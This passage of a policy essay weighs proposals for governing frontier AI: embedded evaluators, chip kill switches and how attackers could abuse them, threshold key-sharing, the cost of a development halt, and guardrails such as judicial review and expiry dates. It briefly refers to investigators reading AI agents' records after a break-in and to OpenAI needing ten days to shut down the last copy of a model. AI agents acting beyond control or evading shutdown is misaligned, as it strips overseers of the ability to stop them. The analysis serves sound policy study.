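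Karpf also objects to Amodei's plan, but he wants the government to do more and thinks company leaders should not design their own oversight. He argues that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) similarly concludes that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

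Amodei's proposed law would meet part of this criticism by making evaluators compulsory. It would also impose the longest waits on whichever company is ahead, so it seems unlikely to entrench the leader. But Karpf's point about pay and careers still stands. To address it, Congress could fund evaluators through a levy on all frontier companies and bar them from working for a company for a few years after evaluating it.

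### If an attacker controls the switch

Sastry and colleagues note that remote kill switches can create security risks. If every AI chip stopped when it received an order signed with a secret key, anyone who stole the key could shut down hospitals, banks and the AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, all at once. A false alarm at Colossus 2 alone would waste about $71 million of computing a day, at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. If chips instead needed regular licences, an attacker could stop them just by blocking the licence server until their current licences ran out.

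Splitting the key among several holders makes it harder to steal. Heim and colleagues describe cryptography that would let several parties share a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, and compare it to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The same method could protect an off switch. Suppose five offices each hold part of the key. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising any one of them, and each office has a 90 per cent chance of responding within an hour.

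| Offices needed to order a stop | Chance that an attacker can trigger one | Chance that a genuine order goes out within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of the five offices looks like a good compromise under these invented figures, which are based on the assumption that the offices fail independently and would all agree to a genuine stop. But a flaw in shared software could let an attacker into every office, and rival governments might well disagree about whether to stop.

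A start switch creates the opposite problem. If a training run needs approval from most of the keyholders, a few of them can block a competitor's harmless run as well as a dangerous one.

### The cost of delay

A halt would lead to more deaths if better AI would have prevented some. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. The table shows how many more would die because of a one-year delay, depending on the share of deaths the delayed AI would have prevented. The last column shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to save the same number of people, on average, out of the 8.2 billion now alive.

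| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 percentage points |

The estimate assumes that a year without new frontier models delays every medical benefit by a full year. This probably overstates the harm, because clinical trials take years however capable the AI is, and doctors and researchers could keep using existing models. Some valuable medical models also need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, according to Sastry and colleagues. A similar project might need approval under MIRI's draft treaty but would stay below the treaty's ceiling. The estimate also leaves out future generations, and counting them would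 make avoiding extinction far more valuable.

Whether a short halt is worthwhile depends mostly on how large the risk is. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and a year of safety research removes a fifth of it, a one-year halt cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, over ten times the largest reduction in the table. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the same year of research cuts it by 0.02 points. At that risk, the delay would lose more lives than it saved if AI would have prevented more than about 3 per cent of deaths.

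Long halts are harder to justify, because each extra year removes less risk. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, then even with a starting risk of 20 per cent, each year of a halt from the twelfth onwards would cause more deaths than it prevented. If AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, this would happen from the nineteenth year. People who favour a halt lasting decades therefore need to believe that safety research will be slower than assumed here, that AI's medical benefits will be small, or that future generations should count for a lot.

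The economic cost is similarly uncertain. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. If new frontier models would raise annual growth by one percentage point, starting a year late would leave output about 1 per cent lower in every later year, a loss of more than $1 trillion each time. The loss would be smaller if much of the extra growth came from wider use of existing models. Rules that also restricted ordinary computing could cost much more. Sastry and colleagues cite research that puts the digital economy at about a tenth of American output, and much of its growth has depended on people being able to use computers without asking permission.

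### Guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose limits on compute controls to reduce these harms. Some of those limits could also slow an emergency response.

| Guardrail | Harms it mainly reduces | Effect on an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting small-scale computing | Surveillance, and costs for small companies | No delay at large sites, but small ones are out of reach |
| Privacy-preserving checks | Surveillance and leaked secrets | No delay to the stop, but investigators start with less information |
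| Divided authority | Political abuse and stolen switches | Some delay, which grows with the number of approvals |
| Judicial review | Political abuse | Delay only if a court must approve the order first |
| Expiry dates | Entrenchment and the cost of delay | No delay, but the halt may end too soon |

An exemption for small-scale computing would spare nearly everyone from the controls. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. But a dangerous model may run on a single server, and better algorithms will let small clusters do more. Governments will eventually have to either shrink the exemption or accept that they can't control everything dangerous and build the defences that advocates of resilience want.

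Privacy-preserving checks that give inspectors only a yes or no are enough for routine monitoring but not for an emergency. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to read what the agents had written to understand what the agents were doing. A law could let investigators open the records after an alarm, provided they logged what they read and an independent inspector checked the log.

Judicial review can be slow. Judge Lin issued her judgment 177 days after Hegseth's designation, and the appeals court issued its judgment after 206 days. Courts can issue temporary orders much sooner, but a court that defers to the government on national security may not want to. Sastry and colleagues would therefore also have the law limit which controls officials may use, what information they may demand and which companies they may regulate. Given the Anthropic rulings, it would be wise to define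 the grounds for a halt narrowly and to require officials to give written reasons.

A law could let officials act quickly while limiting their power by making short stops easy to order and long ones hard. For example, one senior official could stop a system for two weeks, but a court and a second agency would both have to approve any extension. Two weeks would have covered the ten days OpenAI needed to find and shut down the last version of its model in July. The law would also have to prevent the official from reissuing the order as soon as it expired.

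Sastry and colleagues ask for a review of compute controls at least once a year, but not for expiry dates. An expiry date is a stronger check, because the controls lapse unless someone makes the case for keeping them. Expiry dates work well for domestic emergency powers but are riskier in a treaty, since each country would know when the halt was due to end and could stockpile chips and prepare experiments for that day. A treaty could instead require regular votes on whether to relax particular limits, and keep inspections going after a halt ended.
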